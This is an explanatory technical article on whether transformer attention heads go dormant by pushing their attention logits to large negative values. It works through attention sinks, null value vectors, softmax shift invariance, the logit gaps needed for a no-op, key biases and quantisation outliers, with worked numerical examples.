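# Do attention heads switch off by driving their logits to large negative values?

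## What an attention head computes and what it means for it to do nothing

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). It keeps a vector of numbers for each token and updates that vector layer by layer. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the design for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), and most large language models now use some version of it. Its characteristic component is the attention head, which carries information from some tokens to others. If a sentence mentions a dog and later says "it", attention heads bring information about the dog to the later position.

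A large model contains hundreds or thousands of attention heads, many of which do narrow jobs that are needed only occasionally. On other tokens, such a head has nothing useful to add, but the softmax that produces its weights still makes them sum to one over the tokens it reads from. How the head can contribute nothing despite this depends on how it computes its output.

### One query through one head

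A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, which interpretability researchers call the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table, and every later component adds its output to the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that all layers read from and write to, but that does no processing itself. A standard layer consists of a set of attention heads followed by a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network treats each token separately, so information moves between tokens only through the heads.

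An attention head multiplies the current token's vector by a learned matrix to obtain a query, q. It multiplies the vector of every token that it may read from by two other learned matrices, which gives each of those tokens a key, k, and a value, v. The query and keys determine which tokens the head reads from, and the values are the information it reads. In the original transformer, the residual stream had 512 entries per token, and each of a layer's eight heads used queries, keys and values of 64 entries.

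The head then scores each token j by the dot product of the query with that token's key, divided by the square root of d, the number of entries in the query:

zⱼ = (q · kⱼ) / √d

This score is the attention logit. It can be positive or negative and has no fixed bounds. The dot product is divided by √d because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d, and dividing by √d reduces the variance to 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this step the softmax would have extremely small gradients, which would slow learning.

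The softmax turns the logits into attention weights:

aⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The exponential of any finite number is positive, however negative the number, and dividing by the total makes the weights add up to one. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) states that the weights "are positive and sum to one". Weights are exactly zero in one case. Models that generate text from left to right must not read from later tokens, so a mask sets those tokens' logits to minus infinity. But the current token and all earlier ones always remain readable, and their weights still sum to one.

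Finally the head takes the weighted sum of the values,

o = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

multiplies it by an output matrix, and adds the result to the current token's residual stream. The original paper presents this last step differently, joining the outputs of all heads end to end and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that the two descriptions are algebraically the same. Each head has its own block of the large matrix and adds its own term to the residual stream, independently of the others. It therefore makes sense to ask of a single head how much it contributed at a given token, and whether that was close to nothing.

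### What counts as doing nothing

A head performs a no-op at a token when its output is so close to zero that adding it barely changes the residual stream. A head that performs a no-op on the current input is called dormant, though it may be active on other inputs.

The definition concerns the size of the output, which the pattern of attention weights alone does not determine. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, noting that a head's output is a weighted average of value vectors. The average is near zero if almost all the weight falls on one or more tokens whose values are near zero, or if every value in the head is small, in which case the weights hardly matter. Values that point in opposite directions can also cancel. A head may put 97% of its weight on the first token and still not be dormant, because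 if that token has a large value vector, the head adds almost the same large vector at every position.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared twelve rules for identifying inactive heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They set the outputs of the flagged heads to zero and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. On average, they could zero more than 12% of heads, a different set for each input, and keep accuracy within 1% of the intact model's. The most dependable rule compared the average length of a head's output with that of the other heads in its layer. It ranked first for eight models and in the top three for 13. A rule based only on the attention weight on the first token missed more than 7% of the inactive heads. One exam is a fairly loose test of inactivity, since a head may matter for text that the exam does not contain, but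 the ranking of the rules supports defining inactivity by a head's output.

A no-op is useful to a head that needs to contribute at only a few tokens. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found a head in Google's Gemma 7B whose job is to read from an apostrophe and write something substantial at the token that follows it. Without a no-op, at every other token the head would add some mixture of the values of the tokens it can attend to, and later layers would have to work around it. Writing almost nothing by default avoids this problem. Elhage and colleagues describe similar behaviour in induction heads, which attend to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy it. When there is no earlier occurrence, these heads attend to the first token "and do nothing".

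Barbero and colleagues argue that idle heads also benefit the network as a whole. Every active head blends the vectors of different tokens, and in a deep model with a long input, repeated blending can make those vectors so alike that they lose information. To test this, they changed a single word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for instance "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through the layers. It spread much further when they removed the beginning-of-sequence marker (BOS token), which many language models place first and to which idle heads give most of their weight. The result fits the argument, but some of the extra spread may occur because removing the marker makes the input unlike those the model was trained on.

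### A worked example

Suppose a head reads from four tokens, the last of which is the current one, and each value vector has only two entries for simplicity. The first token has a null value, meaning a value vector with length near zero. Its logit is 4.6, and the other three logits are 0. Since exp(4.6) is about 99.5 and exp(0) is 1, the first token receives 99.5/102.5, or about 97%, of the attention weight.

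| Token | Logit | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 0.97 | (0.1, 0) | (0.097, 0) |
| 2 | 0 | 0.01 | (3, 4) | (0.03, 0.04) |
| 3 | 0 | 0.01 | (4, 3) | (0.04, 0.03) |
| 4 | 0 | 0.01 | (5, 0) | (0.05, 0) |
| Total | | 1.00 | | (0.217, 0.07) |

The output has a length of about 0.23, while each ordinary value vector has a length of 5. If the output matrix preserves lengths and the residual stream at the current token has length 20, the head changes the residual stream by roughly 1%. The head therefore does almost nothing, even though its attention weights must sum to one.

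The same head can switch on without any change to its value vectors. If token 3 is an apostrophe whose key matches the query, its logit rises to 9.2 while the others stay the same. Token 3 then gets about 99% of the weight, so the output is close to (4, 3), with a length just under 5.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, give the general argument. By the triangle inequality, the length of the output cannot exceed the weighted average of the lengths of the values:

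‖o‖ ≤ a₁‖v₁‖ + a₂‖v₂‖ + … + aₙ‖vₙ‖

A head that puts nearly all its attention weight on short value vectors therefore has a short output, whatever directions the vectors point in. In the example, the output's length is at most 0.97 × 0.1 + 0.03 × 5, or about 0.25.

Zhang and colleagues studied diffusion language models, which fill in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, the tokens that drew concentrated attention had values with an average length of 2.36, compared with 7.60 for ordinary tokens. With those averages and a 97% weight, the inequality gives a bound of about 2.5, a third of what an ordinary value would allow. By this estimate, the head's output is reduced but not eliminated, though an average over many heads can hide some whose values are much closer to zero. The researchers also trained a model with an extra token whose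 value they fixed at exactly zero. On a set of easy science questions, it scored about as well as a model whose extra token had a freely learned value (55.7 against 55.5), and both did far better than a model with no extra token, at 44.7. The extra token evidently did not need to carry any content.

### The attention sink and its early history

The first token in the example is an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention from many queries regardless of its content. The sink is often the first token. Researchers described this pattern in older models several years before it had that name.

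In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined BERT, a 2018 language model that reads a whole passage at once and has a separator token, [SEP], at the end of each segment. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to [SEP], compared with about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly. Clark and colleagues guessed that attention to [SEP] serves as a "no-op" when a head's function does not apply. In one head, for example, the objects of verbs attended to their verbs, while words that were not nouns mostly attended to [SEP]. As a check, they computed how strongly BERT's prediction error depends on each attention weight, and found that from layer 5 onwards it depended very little on attention to [SEP]. The data did not fit another possible explanation, that [SEP] gathers a summary of the segment for other heads to read, because at [SEP] itself the heads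 put over 90% of their attention on the separators and so gathered very little.

Their account lacked a mechanism, since a large weight on [SEP] could just as well have meant a large contribution from it. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured the length of the vector that each weight multiplies. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for [SEP], against −0.06 for ordinary words. Large weights on [SEP] tended to multiply short vectors, so little information came from that token.

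Models that generate text from left to right showed the same pattern with a different token. In GPT-2 small, Vig and Belinkov found that 57% of attention went to the first token on average, and more than 97% in some heads. They called this "null attention" and excluded it from their analysis as uninformative. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019) proposed giving models a dedicated null position to receive it.

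The current name, "attention sink", comes from an engineering failure. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) wanted models to process text of unlimited length. A model stores the keys and values of past tokens, and an obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent ones. With only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, Llama-2-13B reached a perplexity of 5,158 on a long book. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and a value that high means the model has broken down. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced perplexity to 5.40. The content of the first four tokens hardly mattered, since replacing them with four line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60.

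Xiao and colleagues traced the pattern to the softmax. The attention weights must sum to 1 even when a query matches nothing well, and the first tokens can take the excess weight because every later token can attend to them. Removing those tokens can do a lot of damage. In the worked example, without token 1, the other three tokens share the weight equally, and the dormant head's output becomes twenty times as long, going from 0.23 to 4.6. The same thing happens in every head that relied on the sink.

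Later work found sinks in most of the models examined. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, count a head as having a first-token sink if it gives that token more than 30% of its attention on average. By this measure, 99% of the heads in Llama-3-8B had one on ordinary text, and 91% on random strings of tokens. The first token's value vectors in that model were also much shorter than those of other tokens. But a head can have a sink by this measure without being a no-op, because if it puts 30% of its weight on a null value, the other 70% still goes to other tokens' values.

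The head in the worked example was dormant with logits of 4.6 and 0, none of them negative, and adding the same number to all four would not have changed its weights. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports a theory that heads push the inputs of the softmax to extreme values to keep their updates minimal. Many readers take this to mean that an idle head gives its tokens very large negative logits. Do very negative logits themselves silence a head, or does a gap between the sink's logit and the others do it?

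## The claim that heads drive their logits to extremes

The idea that idle heads push their logits to extreme values comes mainly from a research paper and a blog post. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, proposed that heads do nothing by spreading their logits over a wide range, which keeps growing during training. Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, complained that the softmax gives a head no way to abstain, and described logits far below zero as a model's attempt to abstain. The two accounts describe different logits, though they are easy to confuse.

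### The compression problem behind both texts

Both texts start from a practical problem with quantisation, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory and runs faster. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values. Suppose one entry of a vector is 500 and the others lie between −1 and 1. If the 256 values are evenly spaced over the vector's whole range, they are about 2 apart, and nearly all the ordinary entries round to the same number. Researchers call such isolated large entries outliers.

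*Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization* (2021), by the same Qualcomm researchers as *Quantizable Transformers*, had described this problem two years earlier. When Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort converted BERT to 8 bits, its average score on a set of language tasks fell from 83.1 to 71.0. The drop came almost entirely from converting the activations, the numbers that the model computes as it runs, rather than its learned weights. On MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, 8-bit activations cut the score from 84.9 to 42.7. Keeping one kind of activation at full precision, the residual stream just after each feed-forward network, brought the score back to 82.6.

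The outliers there occupied a few fixed entries of the vector and tended to occur at the separator token, [SEP]. In one head of BERT's eleventh layer, a few large entries in the queries and keys were enough to make most tokens attend to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues had already proposed that attention to [SEP] is a no-op. Bondarenko and colleagues knew of this proposal and suggested that the no-op was the useful part and that the outliers merely helped produce it.

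### Outliers and idle heads

In the 2023 paper, Bondarenko and colleagues trained BERT-base further on MNLI and recorded every feed-forward output in layers 10 and 11 that lay more than six standard deviations from the mean. Only seven of the 768 entries in the output vectors ever contained an outlier. More than 97% of the outliers occurred at [SEP], full stops and commas.

They then looked at a head that put almost all its weight on those same tokens. The tokens had small value vectors, so the head's output was close to zero. On other inputs the head moved part of its weight to ordinary words and updated only some tokens.

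Their reason for choosing the third head was less convincing. Entry 180 had the most outliers, and they matched it to the third head because BERT-base has twelve heads of 64 entries each and entry 180 falls in the third block of 64. But the query and key matrices of every head read the whole residual stream, so entry 180 can affect all twelve heads equally well. The third head does show the no-op pattern, but the position of entry 180 does not link that head to the outliers.

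Earlier work on BERT mostly supports the view that [SEP] is a place to put unneeded attention. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) reports that in the final layer, the token BERT uses for classification attended most to [SEP] on most tasks, and to punctuation on the remaining three. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) instead traced information back to the input words and concluded that [SEP] stores general context for other tokens to read. Both views may be partly right, because a short value vector can contain information about the context and still change the residual stream very little.

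Bondarenko and colleagues found a similar pattern in a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and treats each as a token. Most outliers occurred at uninformative patches, often in the background. Across the test images, they clustered near the edges, where there is usually no object. A head in the next layer gave most of its attention to the same patches, whose value vectors were smaller than average, though not as close to zero as in BERT. The researchers thought the model's small size (22 million parameters) or relatively short training might explain the difference.

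Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds of sink in DINOv2-G, a much larger vision transformer. In the early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as those of ordinary patches, which is consistent with a no-op. In deeper layers, other sinks had value vectors of normal length, and the heads that attended to them added nearly the same substantial vector to every patch. A background patch that draws heavy attention may therefore be passing information to the whole image.

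### From idle heads to outliers in four steps

*Quantizable Transformers* hypothesizes a four-step chain that begins with a head that has nothing to add and ends with outliers that grow during training.

1. The head puts most of its weight on a few uninformative tokens, for which the model has learned small value vectors.
2. To keep the weights on all other tokens near zero, the inputs to the softmax must cover a wide range.
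3. Layer normalisation shrinks large entries, so the previous feed-forward network must produce very large ones to supply that range.
4. The softmax never reaches exactly zero, so training keeps pushing for a wider range, and the outliers keep growing.

The first step describes the dormant head in the worked example, which gave 97% of its weight to a token with a null value. For the second, Bondarenko and colleagues considered the limiting case in which a token's weight is exactly zero. Written with z for the logits, their condition is:

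softmax(z)ᵢ = 0 ⇔ zⱼ − zᵢ = +∞ for some j ≠ i

Token i has zero weight only if some other token's logit is infinitely far above its own. A practical no-op needs a wide gap, but not an enormous one. In the worked example, a logit gap of 4.6 between the sink and the other three tokens was enough. In a passage of 128 tokens, the length used to train BERT in these experiments, if the other 127 tokens all have the same logit, the sink's logit needs to be about 8.3 above theirs for the sink to receive 97% of the weight, and about 11.8 above for it to receive 99.9%.

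The third step depends on layer normalisation. Before a layer's output reaches the next attention heads in BERT, the model subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. A large entry increases the standard deviation it is divided by, so its normalised value grows more slowly than the entry itself. Take a vector of 768 entries in which all but one have a standard deviation of 1. If the remaining entry is 10, normalisation reduces it to about 9.4. An entry of 50 becomes about 24, and an entry of 100 becomes about 27. The limit is just under 28, however large the entry becomes. If a model uses this entry to widen its logits, each further increase in the entry therefore widens them less.

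But the model has other ways to widen the range of its logits. A logit is a product of a query and a key, so larger weights in the query and key matrices would also widen it. Fesser and colleagues point out that a head can produce the required gap either through large activations at the sink or through one strong direction in its query and key matrices. Layer normalisation also multiplies each entry by a learned scale, which can enlarge the entry again after the division. The argument explains why idle heads are likely to produce outliers, but it does not prove that they must.

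Not all outliers seem to come from idle heads. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, compared four large language models. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, has a learned term in its softmax that takes up unneeded attention, so its real tokens do not become sinks. In other models, sink tokens typically have massive activations, which are residual-stream entries far larger than the rest. GPT-OSS's tokens lack these, which agrees with the hypothesis. But a few fixed entries of its residual stream are still unusually large at most tokens. Qiu and colleagues argue that these entries serve to rescale the rest of the vector. In the example above, an entry of 100 shrinks every other entry to about a quarter of its original size. Such rescaling may be useful whether or not any head is idle.

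The fourth step concerns the gradient, which determines how training changes each parameter. If a token has weight a, a small change in its logit changes its weight by a(1 − a) times that amount. This factor is never zero, so as long as a lower weight would improve the model's predictions, there is some pressure to lower it further. Bondarenko and colleagues concluded that outliers "tend to become stronger in magnitude" the longer training lasts.

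But the gradient shrinks as the gap widens. The factor is about 0.01 at a weight of 1% and about 0.0001 at a weight of 0.01%. Many training runs, including those for BERT in this paper, also use weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero at every step. This could eventually balance the remaining gradient and stop the gap from growing. The gap can keep widening because the gradient never reaches zero, but only measurements during training can show how far it goes.

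Bondarenko and colleagues did not provide such measurements. They found correlations in trained models, where outliers, heavy attention and small value vectors occurred at the same tokens, but they did not plot the logits or follow the outliers during training. They also retrained models with two altered forms of attention, clipped softmax and gated attention, and in most cases the outliers became much smaller. This is stronger evidence that ordinary attention contributes to outliers, but it does not show what the logits of an idle head look like.

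### Miller's head that cannot abstain

Evan Miller, a developer of statistics software, read the Qualcomm paper and agreed that the softmax was to blame. In a blog post, he used the function's history to explain why. Physicists used it to predict which energy state a particle occupies, and economists used it to predict which product a consumer buys. In both cases exactly one of the alternatives must occur, as is also true at the end of a language model, where a softmax gives the probabilities of the next token.

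An attention head differs because its output is an optional addition to the residual stream. Miller objected that the softmax makes every head add something, even when it has no information to add, and called the result "a deafening democracy where abstention is disallowed". The problem should be worse with many specialised heads, which more often have nothing to add. In Miller's view, this is why heads put so much weight on commas and other tokens with little meaning, and why outliers appear.

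Miller proposed adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax, which lets the weights sum to less than one. To explain the benefit, he considers a head whose logits are all "significantly less than zero" to keep it from adding anything. With the extra 1, such a head outputs almost nothing. This is the clearest source for the idea that an idle head has large negative logits everywhere. But Miller is comparing two formulas in a limiting case, not reporting logits observed in a model.

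The post contains no experiment. Miller called it an opinion piece and invited readers to test the proposal. Its main empirical claim is that over 97% of outliers "in LLMs" occur at whitespace and punctuation. This overgeneralizes the Qualcomm result, which concerned [SEP], full stops and commas in two layers of BERT-base, a model with 109 million parameters.

### Three different claims

The two texts contain three claims about logits, and each needs different evidence. The all-negative claim is about the absolute level, meaning how high or low one query's logits are as a whole. The gap claim is about the difference between the sink's logit and those of the other tokens, and the widening claim is about how the range of the logits changes over training. The table gives made-up logits for a head with four tokens, with the sink first.

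| Claim | Example logits | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All-negative: every logit goes far below zero | −40, −40, −40, −40 | Miller |
| Gap: the other logits are far below the sink's | 9, 0, 0, 0 | Bondarenko and colleagues |
| Widening: the range grows throughout training | 5, 0, 0, 0 early on, then 9, 0, 0, 0 | Bondarenko and colleagues |

The equation in *Quantizable Transformers* supports the gap claim, because it contains only the difference zⱼ − zᵢ. A model can increase that difference by raising the sink's logit, lowering the others, or doing both. The gap is 9 whether the logits are 9, 0, 0 and 0; 0, −9, −9 and −9; or −40, −49, −49 and −49. The paper's abstract also describes the inputs to the softmax as "pushed to be larger and larger", which does not suggest negative numbers.

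The paper's second step refers to the range of the logits, which is not quite the same as the gap between the largest logit and the rest. Logits of 5, 5, 5 and −20 have a range of 25, but the first three tokens share the attention equally. For a single sink to switch off a head, its logit has to be far enough above the others that it outweighs all the other tokens combined after the softmax.

Several papers from 2026 state the condition in this relative form. Fesser and colleagues require the sink's logit to exceed the other logits by enough to bring its attention weight close to one, and Qiu and colleagues describe sinks as tokens whose logits are larger than the rest. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026), which studies how fine-tuning affects sinks, measures a sink's lead over all other tokens combined as log(a / (1 − a)), where a is the sink's attention weight. The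 lead in the worked example is 3.5 by this measure. To bound how much of the lead a fine-tuning update can remove, the paper counts only changes in the other logits relative to the sink's, so an update that lowered every logit by 20 would count as no change.

The claim that the logit gap widens is based on the gradient argument and on the limiting case, where an attention weight of exactly zero requires an infinite gap. Three years later, Su and colleagues still wrote that it was largely unexplored how attention and value vectors develop together during training.

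The claim that heads switch off by driving all their logits to large negative values has the least support. The Qualcomm equation doesn't specify the logits' absolute level, and Miller offered no measurements. Miller's own limit calculation is evidence against the claim for existing models, because the weights from an ordinary softmax still sum to one when all its logits fall together.

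## Why only differences between logits matter

The softmax ignores any change that moves all of a query's logits by the same amount. This property is called shift invariance, and it follows from the formula for the attention weights. Adding a constant c to every logit gives:

exp(zⱼ + c) / (exp(z₁ + c) + … + exp(zₙ + c))
= exp(c) exp(zⱼ) / (exp(c) × (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))) = aⱼ

Adding the same constant c to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(c), which cancels, so the weights don't change. Conversely, dividing one weight by another gives aᵢ/aⱼ = exp(zᵢ − zⱼ), so two sets of logits that produce the same weights must have the same differences. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) proves both directions as a lemma. The weights therefore determine the differences between logits but not their absolute level.

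Take a head that reads from a sink and 1,000 other tokens. The three rows below differ only by a constant.

| Sink's logit | Each other logit | Sink's weight | Weight on all others combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 | 0 | 99% | 1% |
| 0 | −11.5 | 99% | 1% |
| −1,000 | −1,011.5 | 99% | 1% |

If the sink has a null value, the head is dormant in all three cases. A reader might conclude that the head goes dormant by making logits negative if they saw only the second row, and the opposite if they saw only the first.

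Softmax software normally uses the same property by subtracting the row's largest logit from every entry before applying the formula, which turns the third row into the second. Without this step, the third row would give zero divided by zero, because exp(−1,000) is about 10⁻⁴³⁴, too small for standard 64-bit arithmetic.

### Lowering every logit at once

Suppose all four logits in the earlier worked example are −40. Their exponentials are tiny but equal, so each token gets a quarter of the weight, as if all the logits were 0. The output is the average of the four value vectors, (3.025, 1.75), which has a length of about 3.5, compared with only 0.23 for the dormant head's output. Lowering all four logits to −400 or −4,000 would give the same output. If the logits are unequal and all fall by the same amount, the weights don't change, so an active head stays active. As *Affine-Scaled Attention*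 (2026) puts it, the model "cannot uniformly reduce all weights at once".

Uniform attention can still produce a small output if the value vectors cancel. For example, the average of 1,000 vectors of length 5 pointing in unrelated directions has a length of about 0.16. This output is small because the logits are equal and the values cancel, so it would be just as small with every logit at +40.

Training also does not directly push all of a head's logits down together. Adding the same constant to all of one query's logits leaves the model's loss unchanged, so the derivatives of the loss with respect to those logits sum to zero. If the gradient pushes some logits down, it pushes others up by the same total amount. The overall level of the logits can still drift, because they are computed from weight matrices that change for other reasons, but this drift does not reduce the head's output.

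Miller's limit needs a small correction. It sends k logits to minus infinity and gives each token a weight of 1/k. This is right if the logits become equal as they fall, as in the example with −40. But the formula in the post sends them down one after another, which leads to a different result. Take three logits, all 0:

1. Sending the third logit to minus infinity leaves weights of ½, ½ and 0.
2. Sending the second down as well leaves 1, 0 and 0.
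3. The first token now has no competitors, so its weight stays at 1 however far its own logit falls.

If the logits go to negative infinity one at a time, the limit puts all the weight on the last token left. This mistake doesn't undermine Miller's complaint about the softmax, because the weights sum to one either way. If the last token's value vector is zero, the head does output zero, but only because the other logits become infinitely lower than that token's.

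### The gap that a no-op needs

How far above the others does the sink's logit have to be? Suppose that n other tokens share the same logit and the sink's logit is higher by g. Shift invariance allows us to set the other logits to 0 and the sink's to g. The leftover weight, meaning the total that goes to the other tokens, is then:

ε = n / (exp(g) + n)

Solving for g gives the required logit gap:

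g = ln(n(1 − ε)/ε) = ln n + ln((1 − ε)/ε)

| Leftover weight | 100 other tokens | 1,000 other tokens | 100,000 other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5 | 9.9 | 14.5 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 11.5 | 16.1 |
| 0.1% | 11.5 | 13.8 | 18.4 |

The required gap grows with the logarithm of the context length, so ten times as many tokens add only 2.3 to it. Reducing the leftover weight from 1% to 0.1% adds about the same amount. The gap must be infinite only if the leftover weight is exactly zero, which is the limiting case that Bondarenko and colleagues considered. If the sink's value is zero and the other values have length 5, a leftover weight of 1% produces an output of length at most 0.05.

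Real logits are rarely equal, so the formula needs the sum of the other tokens' exponentiated logits, measured from a common baseline, in place of n. A token that partly matches the query adds more to this sum than the rest. If one of the 1,000 other tokens has a logit 9 above the rest, it adds as much as about 8,100 ordinary tokens. The sink's logit must then be 13.7 above those of the ordinary tokens, instead of 11.5, to keep 99% of the weight.

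*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a related bound on how far softmax weights can be from those of hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest logit. If every other logit is at least β lower, the differences between the two sets of weights add up to at most 2n exp(−β). The gap β needed to keep this total small therefore also grows with the logarithm of n. The paper also notes that multiplying both the query and key matrices by c multiplies every gap by c². Scaling both by 1.5 would turn a gap of 5 into one of 11.25, so a head does not need enormous weights to switch off.

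A logit gap wide enough to concentrate attention in a short text may be too narrow in a long one. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that if the logits stay within a fixed range, every attention weight must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number of tokens, n, grows. They also trained a small model to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention was sharp for sets of that size but spread out as the sets grew. The same arithmetic applies to idle heads. A sink whose logit is 11.5 above the rest gets 99% of the weight among 1,000 other tokens, but only about half among 100,000. Unless the gap widens with the context, a head that is dormant on a short text could start adding unwanted output on a long one.

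### Adding the same vector to every key

Many models add a trained vector b, the key bias, to every key in a head. The logit for token j then becomes:

q · (kⱼ + b) / √d = zⱼ + q · b / √d

The extra term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax. It may differ from one query to the next, but this does not matter, because the softmax handles each query separately. A suitable b could turn one query's logits from 11.5 and 0 into −988.5 and −1,000 without changing what the head does. The absolute level is in this sense a free choice. (Su and colleagues use "key bias" for something else, a learned extra key, which does change the weights.)

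Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) tested this on trained language models in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*. They replaced every key bias in RoBERTa and BART with zeros, ones, tens or random numbers between −5 and 5. The models' final vectors changed by no more than about 0.0001, which they attributed to rounding, and accuracy on three classification tasks stayed the same to four decimal places. Random query biases, by contrast, cut accuracy on MNLI from 90.6% to 41.0%. They also trained GPT-2 small from scratch without key biases, and it reached a loss of 2.9250, compared with 2.9251 for the ordinary version.

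Keys can share a large common part even without a deliberate change. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2024) found in *SageAttention* that each token's key in image and video generators was a large vector common to all tokens plus a small part specific to the token. The common vector has no effect on the attention weights, but it uses up most of the range when the keys are stored in 8 bits. Subtracting the average key solved much of this problem. On one measure of image error, Unidiffuser scored 163 at full precision, 221 with 8-bit queries and keys, and 167 once the average was removed. A head's raw logits may therefore be far above or below zero because of a vector that does not affect where the head attends.

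The key bias is no longer redundant in models with rotary position encoding, a common way to encode token positions in a transformer. This method rotates pairs of entries in each query and key by angles that grow with the token's position, so their dot product depends on the distance between the two tokens. The model adds the bias before the rotation, so the bias rotates with the key. For example, suppose a single pair of entries rotates by one radian per position, the query is (3, 0), and the bias is (4, 0). Before division by √d, the bias adds 12 to the logit of the current token, 6.5 to that of the previous token, and −5.0 to that of the token before it. These amounts differ, so they no longer cancel.

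Su Jianlin (苏剑林, 2023), in *The Amazing Effect of the Bias Term*, tested a rotary model with and without biases on its queries and keys. At the training length of 512 tokens, the two versions had nearly equal accuracies, 52.8% and 52.4%. At 4,096 tokens, the version with biases reached 39.6% and the version without them reached 17.9%. Su later added that such gains were unstable across repeated tests, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The algebra alone, however, shows that the biases can affect a rotary model.

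Adding one fixed vector to all the keys after rotation still leaves the attention weights unchanged. Zhang (2026), in *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware*, uses this to compress the keys of language models, subtracting an average calculated after rotation. In the first layer of Qwen2-family models, this average comes almost entirely from the key bias. The parts of the bias that rotate slowly stay nearly the same over many positions, so they mostly shift the overall level of the logits, while the parts that rotate quickly change the differences between the logits of nearby tokens.

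### Where absolute size does matter

Shift invariance is exact in algebra, but computers round numbers, and they round larger numbers more coarsely. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, the representable numbers near 1,000 are 4 apart. Shifting the logits in the four-token example down by 1,000 gives −995.4 for the sink and −1,000 for the others. Bfloat16 rounds −995.4 to −996, so the gap shrinks from 4.6 to 4 and the sink's weight falls from 97% to 95%. Subtracting the row's largest logit after this rounding cannot restore the lost digits. Keeping the logits in 32 bits until after the subtraction largely avoids the problem, since 32-bit numbers near 1,000 are only about 0.00006 apart.

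*DriveZero* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, shows how large logits can cause errors when a model is converted from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. In a version whose largest logit was 5,125, the conversion changed the outputs by 0.032 on average. The average change was only 0.004 in a version trained with a method that shrinks a head's query and key matrices whenever its largest logit exceeds 1,000. However, shrinking the matrices also narrows the gaps between logits, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of their absolute level.

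Extremely large logits can be a sign that training is failing. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One QK Channel, Many Sources*, deliberately added rounding errors while training models of about GPT-2's size. In one experiment, the query matrix grew out of control and the logits reached 1.7 million, but normalising the queries and keys kept training healthy. A head can switch off without logits anywhere near this large. Even with 100,000 other tokens, a 99% no-op needs a logit gap of only about 16.1.

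Weight decay penalises large weights, so it tends to discourage a large offset in the logits that brings no benefit. The size of a logit cannot exceed the product of the query and key lengths divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query. With d = 64, a logit of −1,000 requires lengths whose product is at least 8,000, for example about 89 each. A gap of 11.5 is possible with lengths of about 7, if the sink's logit is 5.75 and the others are −5.75. Weight decay does not clearly favour either sign, and it does not rule out large logits.

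Some models limit their logits directly. If every logit must lie between −B and B, the sink's logit can exceed the others by at most 2B, when the sink is at B and all the others are at −B. Query-key normalisation imposes such a limit by rescaling each query and key to a fixed length before taking their dot product. Without further scaling, a head with 64 entries per query has logits between −8 and 8. The largest gap is then 16, slightly less than the 16.1 needed for the sink to receive 99% of the attention when there are 100,000 other tokens.

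A limit of this kind can force some logits below zero. To put 99% of its attention on the sink when there are 1,000 other tokens, the head in this example needs a gap of 11.5 between the sink's logit and the others. The sink's logit cannot exceed 8, so the others must be at −3.5 or lower. Negative logits are necessary here, but they are moderate, and the sink's logit is positive.

In practice the limit is often higher, because models usually multiply the normalised queries and keys by learned scales. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) starts both scales at 2, which makes the limit four times as high, and training can raise it further. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) found that the largest logit in a normalised model grew for part of training and then levelled off, and attributed the growth to increases in the learned scales. The *DriveZero* model with a largest logit of 5,125 also used query-key normalisation,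 so the technique does not guarantee small logits.

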